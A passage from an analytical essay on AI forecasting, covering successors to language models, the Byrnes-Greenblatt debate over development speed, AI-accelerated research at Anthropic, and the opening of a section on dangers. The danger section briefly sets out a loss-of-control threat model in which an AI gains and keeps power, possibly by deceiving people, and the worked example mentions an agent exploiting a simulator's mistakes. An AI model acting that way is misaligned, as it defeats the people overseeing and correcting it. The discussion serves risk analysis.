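Improvements in data may carry over least well to a new approach. In seven years, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, fell from about $43,000 to $73. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold drop into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from efficient engineering and 8 from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the cheap modern copy learned from carefully chosen educational pages. If Byrnes is roughly right, selecting better text cut the cost more than any other improvement, and a successor that doesn't imitate text would lose much of that benefit.

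The proposed successors need different things:

| Successor | Text | Video | Recordings of robots acting | Training environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with lasting memory | The main source | Useful | Useful for robots | Existing ones, plus much longer tasks |
| World model | Useful for describing goals | The main source | Needed to learn what actions do | Useful for testing plans |
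| Agent that learns from rewards | Optional head start | Optional head start | Useful for robots | The main source |
| Brain-like learner | Something to read, not to imitate | Experience of the world | Experience of acting | Probably the main source |

A training environment is a place where an AI system can act and see what happens, such as a game, a simulated kitchen, or a computer with a programming task and tests to check the answer. Language-model companies have built many programming environments for training with rewards, and an AI system based on a different approach could use them too. They would be much less useful for a system that has to learn about physical objects or people.

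Video is plentiful, but a video of a hand picking up a cup doesn't record the commands that moved the hand. A system can learn from it what tends to happen next, but not directly what would happen if the system did something else. In 2025, LeCun and colleagues at Meta partly got around this problem with V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It then needed less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to plan simple actions such as picking up an object and putting it down. Needing so little robot data is encouraging for anyone who expects fast development, though these actions are much simpler than running a household.

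### A worked example

Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory shows that an agent can use a method like AlphaGo's to learn from scratch how to run a small simulated warehouse. The laboratory then wants an agent that can run any business.

AlphaGo plays well because it combines a neural network with a search. A Go player has 361 possible opening moves and a game can last 300 moves, so no computer can examine every possible game. The network picks out moves worth exploring and estimates who is winning. The search looks ahead from those moves and usually finds a better one than the network would choose alone. Developers train the network to choose that better move next time, then repeat the process, so AlphaGo has something to learn from at every move. The Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to Jang's interview contrasts this with simple reward training of a language model, which has to work out which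 of 100,000 or more pieces of text led to the right answer.

The warehouse agent could draw on a good deal of existing technology and expertise. Its neural network would run on current chips, and the laboratory could hire engineers who have already trained large models. The agent could use a language model to read emails from suppliers. Like the first AlphaGo, which started by imitating human players, it could start by imitating human managers and then improve through practice.

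The laboratory would have to build simulators of businesses without the kind of exact, one-page rules that Go has. If simulated suppliers always deliver on time, the agent will learn never to keep spare stock, and it will run out the first time winter weather delays a real delivery. The laboratory would also need a new way to search, because a manager has far more possible actions than the 361 points on a Go board and can't list them in advance. It would also need a measure of success. Profit over a year is an obvious choice, but measuring it takes a year in a real warehouse, or about nine hours in a simulation that runs a thousand times faster than reality.

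A world model could serve as the missing simulator by learning from recordings how warehouses behave. The laboratory would then need videos and business records instead of hand-written rules, and it would have to check that the agent wasn't succeeding by exploiting the model's mistakes. With either kind of simulator, chips and engineers might be ready within weeks while the simulators took years. Development has to wait for the slowest input, so large savings on the others may not shorten it much.

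### Byrnes's case for very fast development

Byrnes thinks almost none of this applies to the successor he expects, which learns the way the brain does. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive that looks like a step towards AGI, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, over 0 to 2 calendar years, to reach superintelligence. His ranges start at zero because he wouldn't rule out a single training run that begins with an unimpressive system and ends with a superintelligence. *AI 2027* also predicts very fast progress but expects it to come from language models, with developers or AIs doing millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

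He expects the hardware to be modest too. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI from scratch, though it might take many months, and that researchers would in practice use about ten H100s. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations if GPT-4 is the comparison. At the rate assumed earlier, ten H100s would need about two months for that, and forty would need the two weeks he expects training to take. He leaves the reasons for his hardware estimate to another essay.

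His argument about speed is more developed. He argues that a brain-like system can't acquire human understanding by copying it, as language models do, so any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also have kept it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. A system that can do these things has therefore already overcome the obstacles, and its developers can make it much better than a person by giving it more artificial neurons, running it faster or making copies that share what they learn.

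He challenges people who expect slow progress to name a bottleneck that would let the system do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence for years, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers get stuck on a detail, he thinks 100,000 existing neuroscience papers should help them fill it in, once they understand in outline how the brain works.

The two years start when the method is clearly relevant to AGI, not when somebody first gets it to work, so they don't cover all of its development. Byrnes says making a method clearly relevant takes a lot of work, especially as a new one will get little attention until it can do things that language models can't. Researchers might get only toy demonstrations from it for ten years and then make it superintelligent in one more. Development would then have taken eleven years from the first working demonstration.

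### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the main reply under Byrnes's post. He expects weak versions of any new method to come first, perhaps combined with language models, and the first powerful version to be inefficient and need a large computing cluster. He also expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with far more chips will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

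Greenblatt accepts that there may be a simple core to intelligence but doubts that this makes development quick. He says the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from the first models to current ones took years of work. He suggests that efficiency is the bottleneck missing from Byrnes's account. The first system to match top human experts might need a thousand times the computation a person uses in a lifetime, and removing that waste would take time.

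They also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks almost any method would work better at first with some imitation of human data mixed in, which would make useful systems appear earlier and later progress more gradual. Byrnes argues that imitation can interfere with learning. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and she would learn less if a module in her brain made her repeat his words instead. But developers could use imitation to start the training and then turn it off, as DeepMind did with the first AlphaGo.

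Another commenter disputed the idea that a brain-like method would suddenly start working. Evolution builds brains through small changes that each have to be useful or at least harmless. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty innovations, a machine with six of them should already be able to do something, and finding the other fourteen could take years. Somebody replied that the modern steam engine also developed step by step from cruder machines, but a person who copied a finished engine piece by piece might find that it didn't run until the last piece was in place. So even if the brain's algorithm evolved gradually, researchers might not rediscover it gradually. That depends on whether they copy the brain or work out simpler versions for themselves.

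Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree in large part because they imagine different successors to language models. Byrnes assumes that the next paradigm will be brain-like, won't benefit from imitation, and will need very little computation. Greenblatt assumes that developers can build useful partial versions and that early versions will be inefficient. He also says that even a successor very different from language models probably won't be brain-like. If the successor is a language model with an addition, or a world model made from deep networks, Greenblatt's assumptions are much closer to how AI has developed so far.

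### What Go shows

Both men use Go as evidence. Byrnes compares the future system he describes to AlphaZero, which learned games without human examples and went from skilled to far better than any person with little extra work. Greenblatt tries to measure how much extra computation such a step takes.

He uses standard deviations, a measure of how far something is from the average. About 2 percent of players are more than two standard deviations above the average. If there are between 100,000 and a million Go players, the best should be about 4.5 standard deviations above it. Greenblatt calls a program strongly superhuman if it is three more above that, at 7.5. The gap between a skilled player, at 2, and a strongly superhuman program is therefore 5.5 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in computation adds *r* standard deviations, then

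> extra computation needed = 10^(5.5/*r*)

Greenblatt estimates that *r* is between 2 and 4, based on AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. He concludes that going all the way from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

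He doesn't expect AI in general to improve that fast. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he estimates that once AI matches top human professionals, each tenfold increase in effective compute would improve it by about 1.2 standard deviations, with "huge error bars". He bases this partly on GPT-4, which scored about one standard deviation higher than its predecessor on human exams. Even AlphaGo Zero might have gained only about one standard deviation without searching ahead during games.

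The table shows how much this changes the answer. The last column applies if the new method is already using all the computing power its developers can get when it matches a skilled person, and if the amount they can get grows fivefold a year, the recent growth rate for the largest training runs.

| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Extra computation needed | Years to get it |
|---|---|---|
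| 4 | 24 times | 2 |
| 2 | 560 times | 4 |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 6.6 |
| 1 | 320,000 times | 7.9 |

Better algorithms would shorten all these times, since they have the same effect as more computation. Applying figures from one area to another is also risky, and for his figure of 1.2, Greenblatt assumes that some of the extra computation goes into running more and faster copies. Closing the same gap could take two years or eight, so the Go record can't settle the dispute.

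The answer also depends on how many chips the first skilled system needs. If Byrnes is right about hardware and it runs on ten chips, a company with 100,000 chips could immediately give it 10,000 times as much computation. That is much more than the first two rows require and, on a logarithmic scale, most of what the third requires. If Greenblatt is right and the first skilled system already fills a large data centre, developers have to wait for more chips or better algorithms. The data centres built for language models therefore speed up a method that needs few chips far more than one that needs many.

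The longer history of Go supports Greenblatt. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman. Byrnes can answer that most of those years belonged to older methods, and that the new method improved very quickly once it arrived. He compares language models to the old Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt replies that DeepMind needed vast computing resources, and that the old programs were already strong players by then. If the analogy holds, language models will be doing a substantial part of human work before the new paradigm overtakes them, which will take a year or two and a great deal of hardware. That would be fast, but it would not be a case of a few people training a superintelligence on a handful of chips.

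Go also shows that methods tend to need less computation after they first succeed. OpenAI estimated that only a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level with an eighth of the computation, and Jang says the open-source program KataGo cut the computation needed for a very strong player by a factor of 40 in 2020. A regulator or rival watching for large computing clusters would have seen the first system coming, but might have missed later systems that copied it.

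One reason to be cautious about all these figures is that Go is an unusually easy setting for a computer to learn in, because it can play any number of games and the winner is always clear. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) tested AlphaZero on Hex boards of different sizes and found that results on small boards predicted results on much larger ones. When results are this predictable, developers can plan a large training run in advance. Nobody knows whether a new method would be as predictable in a setting such as a warehouse.

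### Whether progress comes from many small improvements

The history of language models is also evidence about how quickly a new paradigm could develop. If their progress came from thousands of small improvements, development would be slow, because a new paradigm would probably need thousands of its own. Development could be quick once somebody finds the next good design if most of the progress came from a single one.

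Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much worse the models got. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that others in the literature account for less than another tenfold. They attribute most of the rest to improvements that help more as models get bigger, above all the switch from the older LSTM networks to the transformer.

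Byrnes reads this as support for his view. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, made training less than ten times more efficient between 2018 and early 2026. Researchers seem to have got close to the best version of the method fairly soon and spent the remaining years on scale and data, which he thinks the successor to language models will hardly need. He warns that he has no experience of training language models and that the evidence is not very strong.

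*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. They didn't test Muon, a method of adjusting a model's weights that by itself makes training about twice as efficient. Small improvements that look unimportant individually could also matter a lot together. If twenty other innovations each raised efficiency by 10 percent and their effects multiplied, training would become another 6.7 times as efficient.

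Even if Byrnes is right about the small improvements, the findings of Gundlach and colleagues count against his claim that modest hardware would be enough. An innovation that helps mainly at large scale may look unimpressive on ten chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a version of Llama 3.1. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. If the next paradigm is like that, big companies will probably be the first to see what it can do. Byrnes can reply that brains show that general intelligence doesn't need a data centre, at least once evolution has designed them.

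Adding one important component to a language model seems likely to take about one to two years to develop, since nearly everything used for existing models carries over. Reasoning models took less time. A different deep learning system could use the same chips and engineers but would need new data or environments, so it would probably take two to seven years. A method unlike deep learning could take anywhere from about a year to several decades, because nobody knows how long it might work only on toy problems. These are rough judgements, but only in the last case is there much chance that development time alone would put danger decades away.

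### Less waiting, less warning

Slow development of a new AI method gives people more chance to prepare than a long wait for the method to appear, even if both delay dangerous AI by the same number of years. People who hope that dangerous AI is far off tend to treat the two delays as equally good news. Suppose one forecaster expects a successor to language models to appear in 20 years and become dangerous one year later, while another expects it to appear in 5 years and become dangerous 16 years after that. Both expect a dangerous successor in 21 years, but people would have 16 years to study it in the second forecast and only one in the first. They would also be more likely to start that single year unprepared, because it had been easy to believe for two decades that nothing was coming.

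Byrnes expects something like the first forecast, with a shorter wait. He doubts that developers would sell the new system, or even use it much themselves, before it became superintelligent. It would need so little computing power that they wouldn't have to earn money to pay for more, and engineers could spend their time making a much better version instead of preparing the current one for customers. He thinks that until shortly before it became superintelligent, the method would look like probabilistic programming does today, a niche approach with a few useful applications and some enthusiastic supporters. As language models improve, a new method will also have to do more to impress anyone outside the field, so the public could notice it even later.

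Greenblatt's view implies that progress would be easier to see. Weaker versions of the new approach would appear in products, and large training runs need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. Governments might have a few years to react if they recognized what was happening.

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that she thinks much of the remaining disagreement about AI's risks is about how fast AI will change the world. She suspects that many unworried people now expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world very slowly. She suggests asking how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year after AI could do all of scientists' intellectual work. Someone can expect AGI soon and stay calm if their answer is one or two, but an answer of a hundred is reason to worry even if AGI arrives late.

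A plan to start preparing once a successor to language models appears works only if the successor then takes longer to become powerful than the preparation takes. Training specialists and founding a research field can easily take ten years. A sceptic who is confident that the successor is far off, but unsure how quickly it would become powerful, can't promise that those ten years will be available.

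## Whether language models will help find their successor

A language model that can never become a general intelligence might still shorten the search for a method that can. Chip designers, for example, already depend on software that could never invent a chip. If language models speed up AI research, researchers will find new ideas sooner and develop them faster, and forecasts based on how fast people worked in the past will predict dates that are too late. This would be true even if language models stopped improving, because researchers could keep using the existing ones.

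How much language models help depends on what they can do. They could write code for human researchers. They could also run experiments by choosing the settings, starting a training run, reading the results and deciding what to try next. Or they could invent a new learning method, which is the purpose of the search. Researchers have measured the effect on coding fairly often, on experiments a little, and on new ideas hardly at all.

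### Writing code

In early 2025, AI seemed to slow experienced programmers down. METR had 16 experienced open-source developers pick 246 tasks from their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took about 20 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR started a larger trial that August. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers who had been in the first trial, and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with AI having no effect. The range for the first group runs from a 38 percent decrease in task time to a 9 percent increase.

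*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust these newer numbers. Many developers stayed out of the trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and AI probably helps these people most. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. The true time saving was therefore probably larger, but METR can't tell from the trial how much larger.

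More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them late or never. AI agents raised the number of lines of code by 30 percent, but the firms did not complete significantly more software tasks, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The extra code was held up in review, where colleagues took longer to check it, made more comments and asked for more changes.

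Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, reports far bigger changes. Its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Some academics are unimpressed, including Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who is quoted in Scientific American as thinking the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". Chen and Stratton's findings are a reason not to equate the increase in code with an equal increase in research. But a company that trains AI models may have different bottlenecks from an ordinary software firm.

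### Running experiments

The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested a task that is closer to AI research. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model extra training. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This is the gain from using a better model rather than from using AI at all, and it comes from a single task with a very clear measure of success.

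METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI research had sped up across a whole company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

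METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

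Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic announced that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and allowing that the true figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

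Two other figures from Anthropic are harder to interpret. In September it announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If that is the easiest quarter of the work, the effect on the whole could be small. Anthropic also seemed to endorse a claim that AI made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this strictly, to mean that the company would do equally well if it lost its AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The essay considers a gain that large very unlikely.

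### Originating a method

None of these figures shows whether AI can come up with a new way of learning. METR's main estimate is for well-specified tasks, and finding a successor to the transformer is not one of them.

Computers have already discovered some smaller parts of training methods. In 2023, Google researchers described Lion, a rule for adjusting a network's weights that was found by an automatic search through millions of short programs. Google used Lion in its search advertising. In 2025, a team at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a machine-discovered rule for learning from rewards beat the best human-designed ones on a set of Atari games. Neither search used a language model. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests are used to select which changes to keep. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to carry out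 one step in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1 percent.

All three are improvements within deep learning, and are far too small to appear in Alexander's family tree. In each case, people also supplied a score that could be calculated with little computing power.

A bigger discovery might not be public. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company whose AI had found a better architecture would have the same reason to keep it secret, so a lack of published examples would be only weak evidence that AI can't find one.

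### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a better place to see whether AI can find a hidden idea, because mathematicians publish their problems in advance. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who think that somebody would already have found a better AI paradigm if one existed. He noted that a $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame had not produced a proof, and he was unsure whether billions of dollars would have ("I dunno! Maybe! But not necessarily").

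The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Bernhard Riemann linked their irregular pattern to a mathematical object now known as the zeta function. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because a proof should need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between two separate areas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes this remark and reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

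On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the day after the release, certified that the proof was correct.

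Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement, in which Alpöge recalls setting out to combine two very different ideas that already appeared together in a simpler setting. He says he guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, the proof chains together many copies of a construction called a theta lift, and Claude suggested the chain's length. The dated steps toward the proof begin on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and end on 16 November. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, yet he released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

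Byrnes was right that clever people can look for an idea for a very long time without finding it. But the length of the search was a poor guide to how much longer it would last. By Lindy's law, a problem that had been open for 167 years had about a 0.6 percent chance of being solved within the next year. Forecasters did better, but not by much. Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was 2035, and superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, by the end of the year. Lindy's law assumes a constant rate of discovery, and AI had changed the rate.

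The same could happen to the search for the brain's learning algorithm, or for any other successor to language models. In that case, neuroscientists' sixty years of failure would be much weaker evidence of a long wait than it seems.

This comparison calls for caution. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. By his own account it is far from ready, but if it works, a person could have found the idea without AI. Byrnes also suggested that the hidden idea might look simple in hindsight. Alpöge's proof is far from simple now, though he expects others to shorten it enormously.

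### Why a learning method is harder to test

The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams raises the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

Whether language models will help find their successor depends largely on how testable a learning method is. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, which experts had written in Lean long before anyone proved it. There is no such statement of what it means for a method to lead to general intelligence, so researchers have to test for a stand-in, such as learning a game from fewer examples. A method can do well on that test without leading to general intelligence.

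Lean can also check a proof one small step at a time. If a step fails, Claude can try another and keep what it has already proved. A learning method usually has to be nearly complete before anyone can test it with a training run. If the run goes badly, the idea or the settings may be wrong, or the run may have been too small to show the benefit.

Suppose AI proposes 1,000 new learning methods and one of them is right. At 2025 prices, training each one with a human lifetime's worth of computation would cost $200,000, or $200 million for all of them. Several neolabs could afford that, so AI that produces more ideas would be very useful. But if the right method only stands out in a run the size of GPT-4's, which takes nearly seventy times as much computation, testing them all would cost about $13 billion. A laboratory would then need AI that can judge which ideas are worth testing. The Riemann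 proof doesn't clearly demonstrate that kind of judgement, because Claude could make many failed attempts on the way to it.

### How much faster the search could go

Experiments therefore limit how much AI can help, even if it thinks very fast. If a share *w* of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, then

> new time / old time = *w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*

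If half the search time is spent waiting and AI doubles the speed of the other half, the total falls by a quarter, since 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75. Even infinitely fast AI could only halve the original time. The table shows how long a ten-year search would take with AI's help.

| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | Other work 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
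| A quarter | 6.3 years | 4.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Half | 7.5 years | 6.3 years | 5.5 years |
| Three quarters | 8.8 years | 8.1 years | 7.8 years |

A sceptic can argue that large productivity gains will make little difference. If three quarters of a ten-year project is spent waiting, doing everything else four times as fast saves less than two years.

But the formula is too pessimistic, because it assumes that AI does nothing to reduce the waiting. The participants in METR's pilot were making a training script run faster, so that the same chips could run more experiments. AI could also stop hopeless runs early, or predict a result well enough that nobody needs to run the experiment. METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence that AI is already reducing the waiting. If half of Anthropic's research time had gone on waiting and AI hadn't reduced that half, it would have had to make the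 rest nine times as fast to make the overall pace 1.8 times as fast, which is hard to believe. If only a quarter had gone on waiting, making the rest about two and a half times as fast would be enough.

### Whether a language model is just another tool

Byrnes expects people to discover the next paradigm. He grants that language models will probably help, but he says "there have always been helpful research tools" and doesn't think language models belong in a different category from PyTorch, arXiv (a website where researchers share papers) or Google.

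Byrnes's comparison of language models to search engines was easier to defend in 2025. A search engine can find a paper that uses a theta lift, but it has never suggested how many to chain together in a new proof, as a language model did for Alpöge. Byrnes could fairly answer that Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, and that AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. For a forecast, though, how much language models speed up research matters more than whether they count as tools. If they double its pace, their successor will arrive sooner, even if the idea for it comes entirely from people.

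Perhaps the better version of his point is that past progress already includes the help of past tools. Researchers got PyTorch in 2016 and the transformer in 2017, so a forecaster who extrapolates from recent progress is already assuming that useful new tools will keep coming. The forecaster should predict faster progress because of language models only if they help more than the usual new tool. Anthropic's results suggest that they now do, at least for improving language models. Whether they help as much with a different paradigm depends partly on what companies use them for, which at the moment is mostly building the next language model.

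Byrnes adds that he isn't sure he would care if language models did find the new paradigm by themselves, because his concern is what happens afterwards. That makes sense for someone who works on the safety of brain-like AI, but the question matters a lot to someone deciding whether there are decades left to prepare.

### A thousand copies of one researcher

A company could use thousands of copies of a model as research staff. Sutskever has doubted that many copies of the same researcher would be worth much, because a field needs people who think differently.

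If each researcher has a 1 percent chance of finding the right idea in a given year, a hundred who think independently have a 63 percent chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), while a hundred who think exactly alike still have a 1 percent chance. Copies of a language model fall somewhere in between. Developers can start them on different problems, give them different papers to read, or mix models from several companies, but the models may still share the same habits, overlook the same things, and dismiss the right idea for the same bad reason.

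The objection applies mainly to having ideas and much less to running experiments, since a thousand identical assistants can carry out a thousand different tests. Sutskever himself told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an "age of research", when people tried one thing after another, and that the field is returning to it with much bigger computers. An assistant that reduces the work needed for each attempt should be especially useful in that kind of research, even if it never has an original idea.

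### Whether AI must first match human researchers

The commenter who hoped for "a big sigh of relief" after a plateau assumed that language models would have to match human researchers before they could invent a better paradigm. This may be true, but AI can shorten the search without inventing the paradigm itself. In the example where half the time goes on waiting, AI saved a quarter of the total without replacing anyone. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for a similar oversight, objecting that its argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR also found that the report's staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

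If language models stopped improving today, researchers would keep roughly the present speed-up, plus whatever they gained from learning to use the models better, but they couldn't count on the speed-up growing every year. Suppose the forecaster who gives a successor a 20 percent chance of leading to AGI within ten years assumed no help from AI. If the chance is the same for each year of research, cutting the time research takes by a quarter would fit about thirteen years of research into ten and raise her forecast to 26 percent. If the search went 1.8 times as fast, METR's rough figure for AI's effect at Anthropic, her forecast would rise to 33 percent. If her 20 percent already included today's AI tools, it shouldn't change.

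## Whether dangerous AI requires general intelligence

The forecasts discussed so far rest on the assumption that only AGI would be dangerous. This is step 3 of the argument, and sceptics rarely defend it, perhaps because they picture the danger as a machine that takes over the world.

Misuse, accidents and loss of control differ mainly in how much the AI has to do by itself. A criminal can supply whatever a limited tool lacks, including the plan, and an accident can happen without a plan. An AI that takes lasting control has to succeed against people who are trying to stop it.

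| Danger | What the AI has to do | What people contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for mass harm | Make at least one hard step cheaper, faster or easier | The goal, the plan and most of the judgement |
| Accident with an autonomous agent | Take a harmful action where it can do great damage | Access to important systems, and too little checking |
| Lasting loss of control | Gain power, keep it, and cope with whatever people do in response | Possibly a lot, if they hand over power or the AI can hire or deceive them |

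### What attackers already do with AI

Cyberattacks are the best-documented kind of misuse. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that AI tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. Many attackers rely on cheap open models, which anyone can download.

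A November FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes a freely available tool that lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. In one campaign, attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned more broadly about largely automated attacks, which since at least October have targeted several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI, and doesn't mean that the attackers have superhuman machines.) The FBI named no victims or culprits, but *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the American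 cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. That is reassuring about AI acting alone, but it also shows why misuse doesn't require AGI. The attacker already has general intelligence and only needs help with the slow or difficult parts of the job. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects a similar division of labour, with AI making hostile groups quicker and more efficient but probably not changing their aims.

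### How reassuring the cyber centre is

Some of the NCSC's findings also support the sceptics. It says that none of the weaknesses in these attacks are "new or novel", that the tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't get elsewhere, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect, at least for now. In early November, officials said that the surge in newly discovered software flaws had not yet led to a matching rise in attacks that exploit them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

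This is a strong reply to the claim that AI has given criminals an unstoppable weapon, but a weaker one to the claim that AI increases the total harm, because many organisations don't follow good practice. Suppose one organisation in a hundred neglects the basics, and a gang has time to try 200 organisations a year. It will find two victims. If AI lets the gang try 20,000, it will find 200, even though every attack is an old one that the victim could have prevented.

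Attackers may also adopt the tools faster than defenders adopt the precautions. David Chismon, a co-author of the NCSC's November warning, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable. Tools are also difficult to recall. The developer of the tool in the FBI's November alert withdrew it in October, but by late November a count had found 8,427 installations visible on the internet, nine in ten of which had first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of these belong to security researchers, so the count overstates the number of attackers.

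Stolen data is harmful, but a catastrophe might be an attack that cut off electricity to a large region for weeks in winter. Breaking into a power company's computers doesn't necessarily enable an attacker to cause such an outage. It is also easy to blame AI for too much. When technology failures disrupted services across the United States this autumn, officials attributed most of them to technical faults, not attacks. Still, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said of AI's effect on cyberattack and defence, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

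### Biological weapons

A small group could probably do the most damage with a biological weapon, because a pathogen can spread without further effort from the attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

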